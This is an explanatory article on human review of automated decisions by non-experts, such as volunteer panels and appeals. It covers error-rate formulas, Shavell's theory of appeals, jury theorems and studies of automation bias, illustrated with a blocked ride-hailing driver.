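# Human review of automated decisions by non-experts: volunteer judges, appeals and their limits

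## What does it mean for a person to review an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes, or in effect settles, about a person or a piece of content. Social networks use software to remove posts, lenders to score applicants, game companies to ban suspected cheats, and taxi and delivery platforms to suspend workers. Software gets some of these cases wrong, and a common remedy is to have a person check them. This reviewer may be an employee, a volunteer, a juror or an ordinary user, and the job depends heavily on when the check happens and who asked for it.

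A driver for a ride-hailing company opens the app and finds that it no longer offers trips. The company's fraud-detection software has compared the driver's recent routes with the shortest ones, flagged four long detours as an attempt to inflate fares, and blocked the account. Until someone lifts the block, the driver earns nothing. (This driver is imaginary, but Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report from August 2026, describes real suspensions on very similar grounds.) The driver is the decision subject, the person the software made the decision about.

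### Before, after, or on request

Suppose the company's software can only propose a block, and an employee must look at a map of the four trips and approve the block before it takes effect. This is live review, meaning review before a decision takes effect or while the system is acting. If the employee refuses the block because a closed bridge explains all four detours, that is an override, which replaces the system's decision with another.

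Live review comes in two versions that look much the same on a screen. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call it a "gate" if a driver is blocked only when an employee approves, and a "switch" if the block goes ahead by default, say after ten minutes, unless an employee vetoes it. When staff can't keep up with the queue, a gate leaves some dishonest drivers on the road, while a switch leaves some honest ones without work. Baum and Laux also argue that review counts as live if the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A company that holds its proposed blocks overnight for staff to review in the morning is therefore still doing live review.

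Now suppose the block took effect on Monday, and on Thursday a panel of volunteers, perhaps other drivers, reviews the case and votes to lift it. This is after-the-fact review. The panel can override the software as the employee could, but the driver has still lost three days of fares. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers live review the most consequential kind because a person can still prevent the harm at that stage (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

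In other cases, nobody looks at the decision until the driver complains. In a contest, or appeal, the decision subject claims that a decision is wrong and asks someone to change it. The driver may have evidence that neither the software nor the employee had, such as a photograph of the closed bridge. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) describes an appeal process in which a driver who has lost access sees the reason, uploads photos or video and requests a review. The company promises that a real person evaluates every appeal. The driver points out the possible mistake, and someone else rules on it.

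Real arrangements mix these. In November 2016 Uber agreed to let drivers in New York appeal the loss of their accounts to five fellow drivers, selected by the company and a drivers' association, the Independent Drivers Guild, according to Quartz's *Uber drivers fired in New York can now appeal*. This was both an appeal and an after-the-fact review by peers. According to Uber's own page on the scheme, *Driver deactivation review panel* (Everett, 2020), drivers could not appeal over criminal activity or physical or sexual altercations, and Uber had the final say on which other cases qualified. The remaining cases had some room for dispute, such as cancelling too often or declining too many rides, according to Engadget's *Former Uber drivers can appeal bans in New York City* (2016).

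Drivers on such a panel know a lot about driving, but they count as non-experts here because they have no professional training in investigating fraud or in the software that detects it. Official guidance tends to assume a different kind of reviewer. The EDPS, for instance, defines the human operator as a person with proper training to supervise the system and enough authority to override it. Neither a volunteer juror nor a blocked driver would meet that definition.

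All these reviewers judge a single driver's case, whereas an audit examines the whole system, for example to check whether it blocks too many people in districts with out-of-date maps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes the two levels using a hiring tool that transcribes applicants' speech and then scores it, but makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling a single application can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently. People overseeing the whole system can switch off scoring for everybody, and those responsible for compliance can propose a fix. Neither level replaces the other, because lifting fifty blocks caused by the same bad map doesn't correct the map, and correcting the map may not unblock the drivers already affected.

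When there are too many decisions to check them all, an organisation may have people review a sample afterwards. The EDPS points out that an error in a case outside the sample may go unnoticed, leaving the person affected with no immediate route to redress.

### What review is supposed to achieve

Organisations that add a reviewer rarely say what the reviewer is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine possible reasons in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of American and European law, including slowing a system down and preserving somebody's job. Four aims recur in arguments for review by non-experts: fewer errors, fairer outcomes, acceptance by the people affected, and someone who can be held responsible.

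Fewer errors is the obvious one. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, software with which Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of benefit fraud and began taking their tax refunds and wages, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were. The gap is large, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a process that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time is hardly a success. (Whether a reviewer lowers the total also depends on how many right decisions the reviewer spoils.)

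Fairness depends on who bears the errors as well as how many there are, and appeals can reduce the number of errors while distributing the remaining ones less fairly. Suppose the fraud software wrongly blocks 100 drivers, 50 of them fluent in the company's language and 50 not. Appeals reverse the blocks on 40 of the fluent drivers, who explain themselves well, and 10 of the others. Wrongful blocks fall from 100 to 50, but the less fluent drivers' share of them rises from 50% to 80%.

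Acceptance can vary independently of both. People tend to tolerate a decision better when somebody gives them reasons for it and hears their side, and Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the larger AI's part in it was. They conclude from this that a human could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the human's reasons are any good. A friendly employee who approves every block without checking it might satisfy more drivers than a careful one who never writes back. Another argument, based on dignity, is that a person facing a serious decision deserves to have another person consider it. On the strong version of that view, the reviewer's presence has value even if no outcome ever changes.

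The fourth aim is to have somebody answer for the result. This is reasonable if the reviewer had the power, information and time to decide otherwise, but often the reviewer did not. Crootof and colleagues borrow two terms for a reviewer in that position. A "liability sponge" absorbs the blame, and a "moral crumple zone" protects the system and the people who built it by taking the blame. An employee with twenty seconds per block fits both descriptions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against making scapegoats of reviewers, because many failures of such set-ups are outside their control. A volunteer panel has the opposite weakness. If five drivers vote and get it wrong, it is hard to say that any of them should answer for it, and the company can blame the vote.

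### Why ask people without training?

What human review can involve depends partly on how many decisions there are to check. Large online platforms in the EU must report their moderation decisions to a public register, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded about 3.8 billion of them over six months in 2026, 43% of them fully automated. That is roughly nine million automated decisions a day. Even at one minute each, checking them all would take about 19,000 people working eight hours every day.

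Volunteers are plentiful and cost little. On Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform, users vote on whether a customer's harsh review should stay up when the restaurant objects to it. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reported that more than six million people had registered as jurors. They qualify by getting through five practice cases and receive coupons at most. They settle disputes between customers and restaurants rather than review decisions by software, so the scheme shows more about how many people will volunteer than about how well they judge. One user complained that some jurors voted on the parties' tone or for whichever comment was funniest.

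Non-experts may also know things that the operator does not. Some communities use slurs among themselves that would be insults from anyone else. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that automated moderation misses how much attitudes to such language vary within those communities. A member might immediately recognise a usage that a professional moderator from elsewhere would have to look up. Similarly, a panel of local drivers would probably know about the bridge.

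Reviewers also differ in how independent they are. An employee who overrides the software too often may have to answer to a manager. The EDPS describes Polish employment offices where advisers had formal authority to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. A volunteer has no such manager. According to Uber's *Growing and growing up*, the company hoped that trying out hearings before other drivers in Seattle would bring more transparency and accountability and give drivers "an additional voice". But volunteers may be less independent than this suggests. In New York, Uber helped to choose the panel and controlled which cases reached it.

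None of these reasons helps when understanding the decision takes training. The EDPS cites reading medical scans and scoring mortgage applicants as tasks where a reviewer without knowledge of the field may be unable to challenge the system at all.

### When there is a right answer, and when people dispute it

An automated decision can be factual or norm-based. If a game company bans a player for using cheating software, the decision is factual, because it depends on whether the program was running on the player's computer during the match. A reviewer who has only a video of the match may well judge wrongly, but a later confession or a log file could settle the question. A ban for an abusive remark is norm-based, because it depends on how a rule or a community's standards apply to undisputed facts. Reviewers can agree on exactly what the player said and still disagree about whether it was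 abuse.

Most rules involve both factual and normative questions, and people answer the two differently even when one answer seems to follow from the other. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with paid online workers, using made-up rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. One group said only whether certain features were present, such as a high sugar content in a meal. Another group read a rule prohibiting those features and said whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 workers from each group judged each item. Any one of the features was enough to break the rule, so the two groups' answers should logically have matched. But the workers who judged the rule directly found fewer violations, by up to 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points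 for meals and dogs. Telling the first group the context for their judgements did not remove the difference.

The wording of the question could therefore matter to the blocked driver. The same volunteers might say yes to "Did the driver take long detours?" and no to "Did the driver break the rule against inflating fares?". The driver's case is probably also harder to judge than those in the experiment, because Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately left out features that depend on someone's intentions, and fraud depends largely on them.

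Disagreement about abusive language goes beyond wording. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report that when a comment counts as toxic, on average over a third of the people labelling it disagree with that label, even after a correction for careless answers. They think much of this disagreement is permanent because people differ on where harassment begins. Somebody therefore has to choose whose view counts. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify the make-up of a jury, then used software to predict how such jurors would vote. The moderators' juries were far more diverse than the people who labelled the original data, and the verdict changed on 14% of comments.

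Outsiders also don't err in one consistent direction, so a designer can't simply correct for their errors. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites earlier work in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both had received training. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared people's ratings of content aimed at their own group with outsiders' ratings of the same content. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. A company can count how often its reviewers wrongly uphold a cheating ban once the facts come out, but to count their mistakes about abusive remarks, it must first decide whose reading is correct. The same panel may do well by one group's standards and badly by another's.

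## When does adding a reviewer reduce errors?

A reviewer removes some errors by overriding wrong decisions and creates others by overriding right ones. Whether total errors fall depends on the share of the system's decisions that are wrong (the error rate, e), the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides (the hit rate, h), and the share of right decisions that the reviewer overrides (the false alarm rate, f).

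Suppose fraud-detection software proposes to block 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom are honest, so e is 10%. An employee checks every proposal, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The employee clears 60 of the honest drivers and leaves 40 blocked, but also clears 45 of the 900 dishonest ones. That makes 85 wrong outcomes where there would have been 100, or 8.5%. In general:

error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

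The first term is the errors that the reviewer missed, and the second is the right decisions that the reviewer spoiled. Review helps if the sum is smaller than e, which rearranges to:

h/f > (1 − e)/e

The left side measures how much more readily the reviewer overrides a wrong decision than a right one, and here it is 60/5, or 12. The right side is the number of right decisions for every wrong one. At an error rate of 10%, that is 9, which is less than 12, so the employee's review reduces errors. If the company improves the software until only 50 of the 1,000 drivers are honest, the employee fails to clear 20 of them and wrongly clears 47.5 of the other 950 on average. The error rate is then 6.75% with review, compared with 5% for the software alone.

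The employee is as good at reviewing as before, but there are now 19 right decisions they could spoil for every wrong one they could fix. Their review reduces errors only when more than about 7.7% of the automated decisions are wrong.

| System's error rate | h/f needed for review to help | Error rate after review (h = 60%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12% |
| 10% | 9 | 8.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 6.75% |
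| 1% | 99 | 5.35% |

If an automated system gets 1% of decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches every error but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions adds more errors than they remove. A reviewer who tossed a coin would have reduced the errors made by Michigan's MIDAS software, because its error rate was so high.

The formula applies only to yes-or-no decisions, because with more than two options a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. It also requires an agreed right answer, which decisions based on norms often lack.

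### Better systems leave harder errors

The table uses a fixed hit rate, which probably overstates how well the reviewer performs. As a system improves, the errors that remain may be ones that people also find hard to see.

Face recognition software scores how alike two photographs are and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A stricter threshold lets through fewer false matches, and only between people whose faces the software scores as very similar. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, collected false matches from four commercial systems at three levels of strictness. The loosest level allowed between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000, and the strictest between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The 801 reviewers were volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each viewed 12 pairs of photographs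 on a tablet and rated how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. They caught some false matches, but fewer at the stricter settings, and their success also varied with which system had produced the false match.

Edakoth and colleagues made the test harder than real work by picking the highest-scoring false matches at each level. But it was also easier, because nine of the twelve pairs were false matches and the volunteers never saw what the software had decided. A border officer might go weeks without seeing a false match, and when one appears, the screen already shows that the software approved it.

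*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. So a lower error rate raises the ratio a reviewer must reach and probably lowers the ratio the reviewer achieves.

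The number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. In *Flow-by-Flow*'s example, an agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Such an organisation has more errors to find and less chance of finding them by checking everything.

### How ready should a reviewer be to override?

Reviewers can raise both their hit rate and their false alarm rate by overriding more often, or lower both by overriding less. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer reports an error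 on given evidence. Langer and colleagues apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, once someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

In the usual version of signal detection theory, each case gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that the decision is wrong. The strength of this impression follows one bell curve for correct decisions and another of the same width for wrong ones. The curves overlap, but the impression is stronger on average when the decision is wrong. The reviewer overrides the decision whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 1.9.

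Suppose a manager tells this reviewer to override only in clear cases, and the false alarm rate drops to 1%. If d′ stays the same, the hit rate drops to about 33%. The reviewer now misses two errors in three, but the ratio h/f rises from 12 to 33. With software that is wrong 5% of the time, the error rate after review falls from 6.75% to 4.3%. This improvement comes entirely from overriding less often, since the reviewer is no better at telling errors from correct decisions.

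In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Peh, Dodgson and colleagues derive the best threshold for checking tasks from the odds of an error and how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. They are designing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. For the reviewer above, the best threshold reduces the error rate from 5% to about 4.2%. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time, the best threshold is so strict that the reviewer catches about 7% of the errors, and the total error rate falls from 1% to 0.97%. A reviewer who uses the best threshold never makes things worse, but such a small improvement hardly seems worth paying for. Most real reviewers also don't know the system's error rate, so they have little basis for setting their threshold.

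Costs matter because the two mistakes are seldom equally bad. An honest driver who loses a month's income probably suffers more than the company does when a dishonest driver keeps inflating fares. If a wrongful block counts k times as much as a dishonest driver let go, review is worthwhile when:

h/f > (1 − e)/(e × k)

With the original reviewer, k has to be at least about 1.6 at an error rate of 5%, which many people would accept, but above 8 at an error rate of 1%. In other cases, a wrongful block may be the less serious error. If the software blocks drivers it suspects of endangering passengers, a company might count unblocking one dangerous driver as equal to five wrongful blocks. The reviewer would then need a ratio of 45 even at an error rate of 10%.

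### What appeals change

In the calculations so far, the reviewer looked at every decision. With appeals, the people affected choose which decisions are reviewed, and they often know whether the decision was right.

Suppose 10,000 drivers are blocked and 500 of them (5%) are honest, and that 40% of the honest drivers and 5% of the dishonest ones appeal. The reviewer then receives 200 appeals from honest drivers and 475 from dishonest ones, so about 30% of the appealed blocks are wrong, compared with 5% of all blocks. The original reviewer, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, lifts 120 of the wrong blocks and about 24 of the correct ones. That leaves about 404 wrong outcomes, or 4.0%. If the same reviewer checked all 10,000 blocks, the error rate would rise to 6.75%.

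Appeals filter the cases before the reviewer sees them, because an honest driver here is eight times as likely to appeal as a dishonest one. Multiplying this factor by the reviewer's own ratio of 12 gives 96, so review by appeal reduces errors as long as the software is wrong more than about 1% of the time.

But 300 of the 500 wrong blocks (60%) never reach the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer could not push the error rate below 3%. A reversal rate is also a poor guide to how often a system is wrong. The reviewer reverses 21% of appealed decisions, about four times the software's true error rate. As a share of all blocks, reversals come to 1.4%, far below that rate.

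Whether a reviewer reduces errors depends largely on who appeals. If appealing took one tap, perhaps 90% of honest drivers would do it and 60% of dishonest ones. An appeal would then multiply the odds that a driver is honest by only 1.5, and the same reviewer would raise the error rate slightly, to 5.15%. Reviewers therefore need to be more accurate when appealing is easy. People also don't appeal against mistakes in their own favour, so reviewers never see the dishonest drivers whom the software failed to block.

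The system can also select cases for review by sending people only those with uncertain scores. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) models this with two thresholds. The software accepts cases that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and passes the rest to human reviewers, up to a workload limit. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 blocks fall in the uncertain middle and include 300 of the 500 errors. The same reviewer would bring total errors down to about 3.6%, a little better than with appeals. The framework's own estimates are more optimistic because it counts false positives only among the cases that the software accepts alone, as if reviewers never made any. This kind of selection also can't find a wrong block that the software scored with high confidence, such as one based on an out-of-date map, though the driver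 who met the closed bridge can identify that error.

### Shavell's theory of appeals

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives the standard account of why appeals in court might be worth having. It compares them with spending the money on better trials. A better trial costs more in every case, whereas an appeal costs something only when somebody brings one. If losing parties tend to know when the court has made a mistake, their appeals direct the higher court to the cases that need correcting. This is also a reason to let the losing party start the process instead of having the higher court pick cases.

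Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives the example of a litigant who would gain $100,000 from a reversal. The appeals court reverses 80% of mistaken decisions and 30% of correct ones, so an appeal is worth $80,000 on average to a victim of error and $30,000 to anyone else. If appealing costs $50,000, only victims of error will appeal. If it costs $10,000, everyone will, but the state can limit appeals to victims of error by charging a $40,000 fee. If it costs $100,000, nobody will appeal unless the state subsidizes appeals, and with a $50,000 subsidy only victims of error will.

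Once appellants sort themselves in this way, appeals are worth having if the harm from an uncorrected error exceeds the cost of an appeal plus the harm expected from errors that survive it. In Shavell's example, an error does $500,000 of harm, an appeal costs society $150,000, and the court fails to reverse one error in five. Appeals therefore halve the average cost of an error to $250,000. When appeals work, it also makes sense to spend less on getting the first decision right, which companies may welcome. But this only follows if the victims of error appeal. If 60% of them don't, as in the drivers' example, most errors still do their full harm.

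The theory assumes that litigants can recognise errors and that the appeals court is at least somewhat more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. Shavell acknowledges that appeals correct fewer errors when litigants can't recognise them. A driver knows that the bridge is closed, but a rejected job applicant may not know whether the software misread the application.

The fee also works less well when people have different amounts at stake. A dishonest full-time driver might gain $10,000 from getting the account back, while an honest part-time driver might gain $2,000. With the same reversal rates as before, an appeal is worth $3,000 to the first and $1,600 to the second, so any fee high enough to deter the dishonest driver also deters the honest one.

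A more theoretical dispute concerns whether judges infer anything from the fact of an appeal. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objects that Shavell treats judges as automatons. If only victims of error appealed, a thinking judge would realise this and reverse every decision. Everyone would then appeal, and appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from right ones. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment*, stands by the assumption that judges consider only what happened at the trial, and adds that citing the appeal itself as a reason would look unseemly.

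Shavell's answer is fairly convincing for courts, which have strict rules of evidence, but volunteers and company staff usually have no such rules. Under signal detection theory, they even have a reason to draw the inference, because the best threshold for overriding a decision is lower when 30% of cases are errors than when 5% are. Reviewers who acted on this would correct more errors at first but attract more unfounded appeals later.

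Sorting is imperfect in practice. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. Appeals can still be useful when most of them fail. In the drivers' example 79% fail, but appeals still remove about a fifth of all errors. Shavell nevertheless considers much of the effort wasted, and proposes letting appellants request a cheap preliminary look before a full appeal. In one illustration, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The look shows whether the chance of success is 10% or 90%. On these figures, it pays to start with the look if the appellant's own estimate of success is between about 23% and 69%. With a lower estimate the appellant should drop the case, and with a higher one go straight to the full appeal.

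Appeals may also prevent errors. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of reversal leads adjudicators to make better decisions. Software has no reputation to protect, so with automated decisions the threat has to influence the company that runs it, for instance because each appeal costs the company money.

### Does a panel do better than one person?

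Uber put New York drivers' appeals before five fellow drivers instead of one. The mathematical argument for such panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem applies when a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote and one of the answers is correct. It assumes that every juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, one juror's vote provides no information about another's. Under these assumptions, adding jurors (in pairs, to avoid ties) makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

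With five jurors who are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right in 30.9% of cases, four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With fifteen such jurors, the majority is right 95% of the time. If each juror is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single juror. For example, five jurors who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority in only 31.7% of cases.

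If the software is right 95% of the time, having a panel of five with 83.7% accuracy decide every case afresh would more than triple the error rate, from 5% to 16.3%. The same panel can reduce errors if it reviews only appeals. In the earlier example, the software was right about only 70% of the blocks that drivers appealed. One juror would do no better than that, but the panel would be right considerably more often.

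Panels gain even more when their members rarely raise false alarms. Suppose five people, each with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, vote independently on every block. The majority's hit rate is 68%, and its false alarm rate is about 0.1%, because at least three people would have to make the same rare mistake. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the panel reduces errors to 1.7%, whereas one such reviewer raises them to 6.75%.

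All of this assumes that jurors err independently, but jurors who look at the same file don't. Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 100%. Suppose the five drivers see only the company's map of the route, which is out of date and points to the wrong verdict in one case in five. Each driver reads the map correctly five times out of six. A single driver is still right 70% of the time, but the majority of five is right only 77.9% of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 80%. If the jurors also see the software's verdict before they vote, that verdict becomes shared evidence too and can mislead them all at once.

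This illustrates what Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises, competence and independence. For any given map, the jurors' votes are independent. But when the map is wrong, each juror has only a one-in-six chance of being right, so the jurors are not competent in every case. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore doubt the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

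Shared bias has a similar effect on average accuracy but a worse effect on particular people. Suppose jurors are right 80% of the time about three-quarters of drivers, but only 40% of the time about the remaining quarter, who write their appeals in poor English. Each juror is again right 70% of the time overall, and a panel of five is right 78.6% of the time. The panel raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2% for the first group but lowers it from 40% to 31.7% for the second. With 101 jurors, accuracy for the second group would fall to about 2%.

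## How often do people catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Experiments seldom report a reviewer's hit rate or false alarm rate directly. Most measure the accuracy of people alone, of the software alone, and of people who have seen the software's answer. If people who have seen the answer are still less accurate than the software, adding them as reviewers makes decisions worse.

### Judging without the software's answer

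Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared one widely used tool, COMPAS, with 400 paid online workers presumed to have no experience of criminal justice. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the workers' pooled answers were correct for 67% of the 1,000 defendants in the study, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. The workers had seven pieces of information about each defendant, while COMPAS uses 137.

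A single worker was right 62% of the time on average, so pooling answers helped only a little. About 20 workers judged each defendant. If they had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 86% of the time. But they all worked from the same few facts, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

If such a crowd had reviewed COMPAS's predictions and replaced them wherever it disagreed, the error rate would have fallen only from 34.8% to 33%. The crowd's pooled answers and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Together with the accuracy figures, this means that the crowd was right in about 47% of the cases that COMPAS got wrong, but wrong in about 22% of those that it got right.

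Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 online workers and changed some of its conditions. Dressel and Farid had told workers after every answer whether it was right, and 48% of their defendants had reoffended. Lin and colleagues got a similar result with the same defendants. Workers were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS. They then asked workers about violent crime, for which police had rearrested only 11% of the defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while workers were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right 89% of the time. The workers overestimated the risk even though Lin and colleagues repeatedly told them how rare reoffending was.

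Some workers received ten more facts about each defendant, on subjects such as employment and drug use. This barely changed the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions by either the workers or the researchers' statistical models. It did make the models better at ranking defendants by risk, but not the workers. In one set of records, where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that workers rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The half rated riskiest by an existing risk tool included 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the researchers' own model included 80%.

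The even split between reoffenders and others probably helped Dressel and Farid's workers more than the immediate feedback did, because overestimating risk reduces accuracy less when half the people reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, suggests that the workers probably did well because of the feedback. That can't be the whole explanation, since Lin and colleagues' workers judged the same defendants almost as well without feedback.

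Both experiments compared people with simple statistical tools, so they don't show how people compare with current AI. They are still relevant to review because they suggest that people can badly misjudge how often rare events happen, and an accurate system's errors are rare events.

### When the answer is already on the screen

A reviewer usually sees the system's decision before forming an opinion, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that follow from this bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system flagged nothing, as when an employee overlooks a dishonest driver because the fraud software raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation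 despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer approves a driver's block even though a notice about the closed bridge is on the same screen.

Anchoring is a more general effect, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they saw first. An employee who would have put the chance of fraud at 40% might say 70% after seeing the software's figure of 90%. This can happen even if the employee has carefully read all the evidence, including the notice about the bridge.

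People can also err in the opposite direction, ignoring a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, which is called algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly concerned questions a person could in principle answer, such as what is wrong with an aircraft or a patient, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned predictions, such as future sales or reoffending, where even the best system is often wrong.

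Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how strongly a risk score pulls people's estimates. They asked 554 online workers how likely various defendants were to commit a crime or miss their court date if a judge released them before trial. All the workers saw the same facts about the defendants, but only some saw the score. Green and Chen calculated the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant as:

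influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

In this formula, r is the score, c is the average estimate of the workers who didn't see it, and t is the average estimate of those who did. An influence of 0 means workers ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The average influence was 0.61, so a score of 60% would have raised an estimate of 30% to about 48%.

Seeing the score made the workers more accurate, but copying it would have made them more accurate still. With 50% as the cut-off for predicting trouble, the false positive rate was 17.7% for workers without the score, 14.8% for workers with it, and 10.1% for the score alone. Only 24% of the workers who saw the score did better than the score over the 25 defendants they assessed. The more confident workers were in their own predictions, the worse they did, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on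 their cases.

On average, these workers trusted the score too little. Urging them to be more sceptical in order to prevent automation bias would probably have made their predictions worse.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, with participants including doctors, students and online workers. They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the set-ups, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, roughly as a reviewer does.

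The average combines opposite results. People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when people were better (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen layout, the same pool of online workers and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. For every 100 reviews, they changed the AI's answer from right to wrong four more times than from wrong to right. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to bring its error rate down from 27% to 10%.

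Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a problem for human review, because an organisation has more reason to use software when it clearly outperforms the staff, and that is also when those staff are less suited to checking it.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller group of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This estimate is lower than the one from 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the problem has not necessarily grown. *AutoAnalysis* also found that AI improved online workers'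 performance less than other people's, so experiments with online workers, including Green and Chen's, may understate what other people can do with AI.

### When the reviewer knows something the system doesn't

Green and Chen's workers saw the five facts that went into the score, plus each defendant's race and sex. They had almost no other information to help them correct the score. Reviewers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more information.

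The hotline's call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They hear the caller's account and can look up official records about the family. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed those records into a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of outcomes such as a child's later removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal was at least 18, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

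A fault in the tool made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so a family's record could look emptier than it was. Some of the scores workers saw were wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

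The workers most likely succeeded because they had information the score lacked. A caller's description of a hungry child, for example, didn't depend on the broken database query. Workers could also open the records and find entries that the score had counted as zero. They were trained staff, but training alone probably wouldn't have revealed the fault to someone who saw only the score. The blocked driver with a photograph of the closed bridge has no training, but similarly has information that the automated decision lacked.

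In the study, a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown with correct inputs, whatever later happened to the child. The workers may therefore have been good at noticing faulty data but not at noticing mistakes the tool made with correct data.

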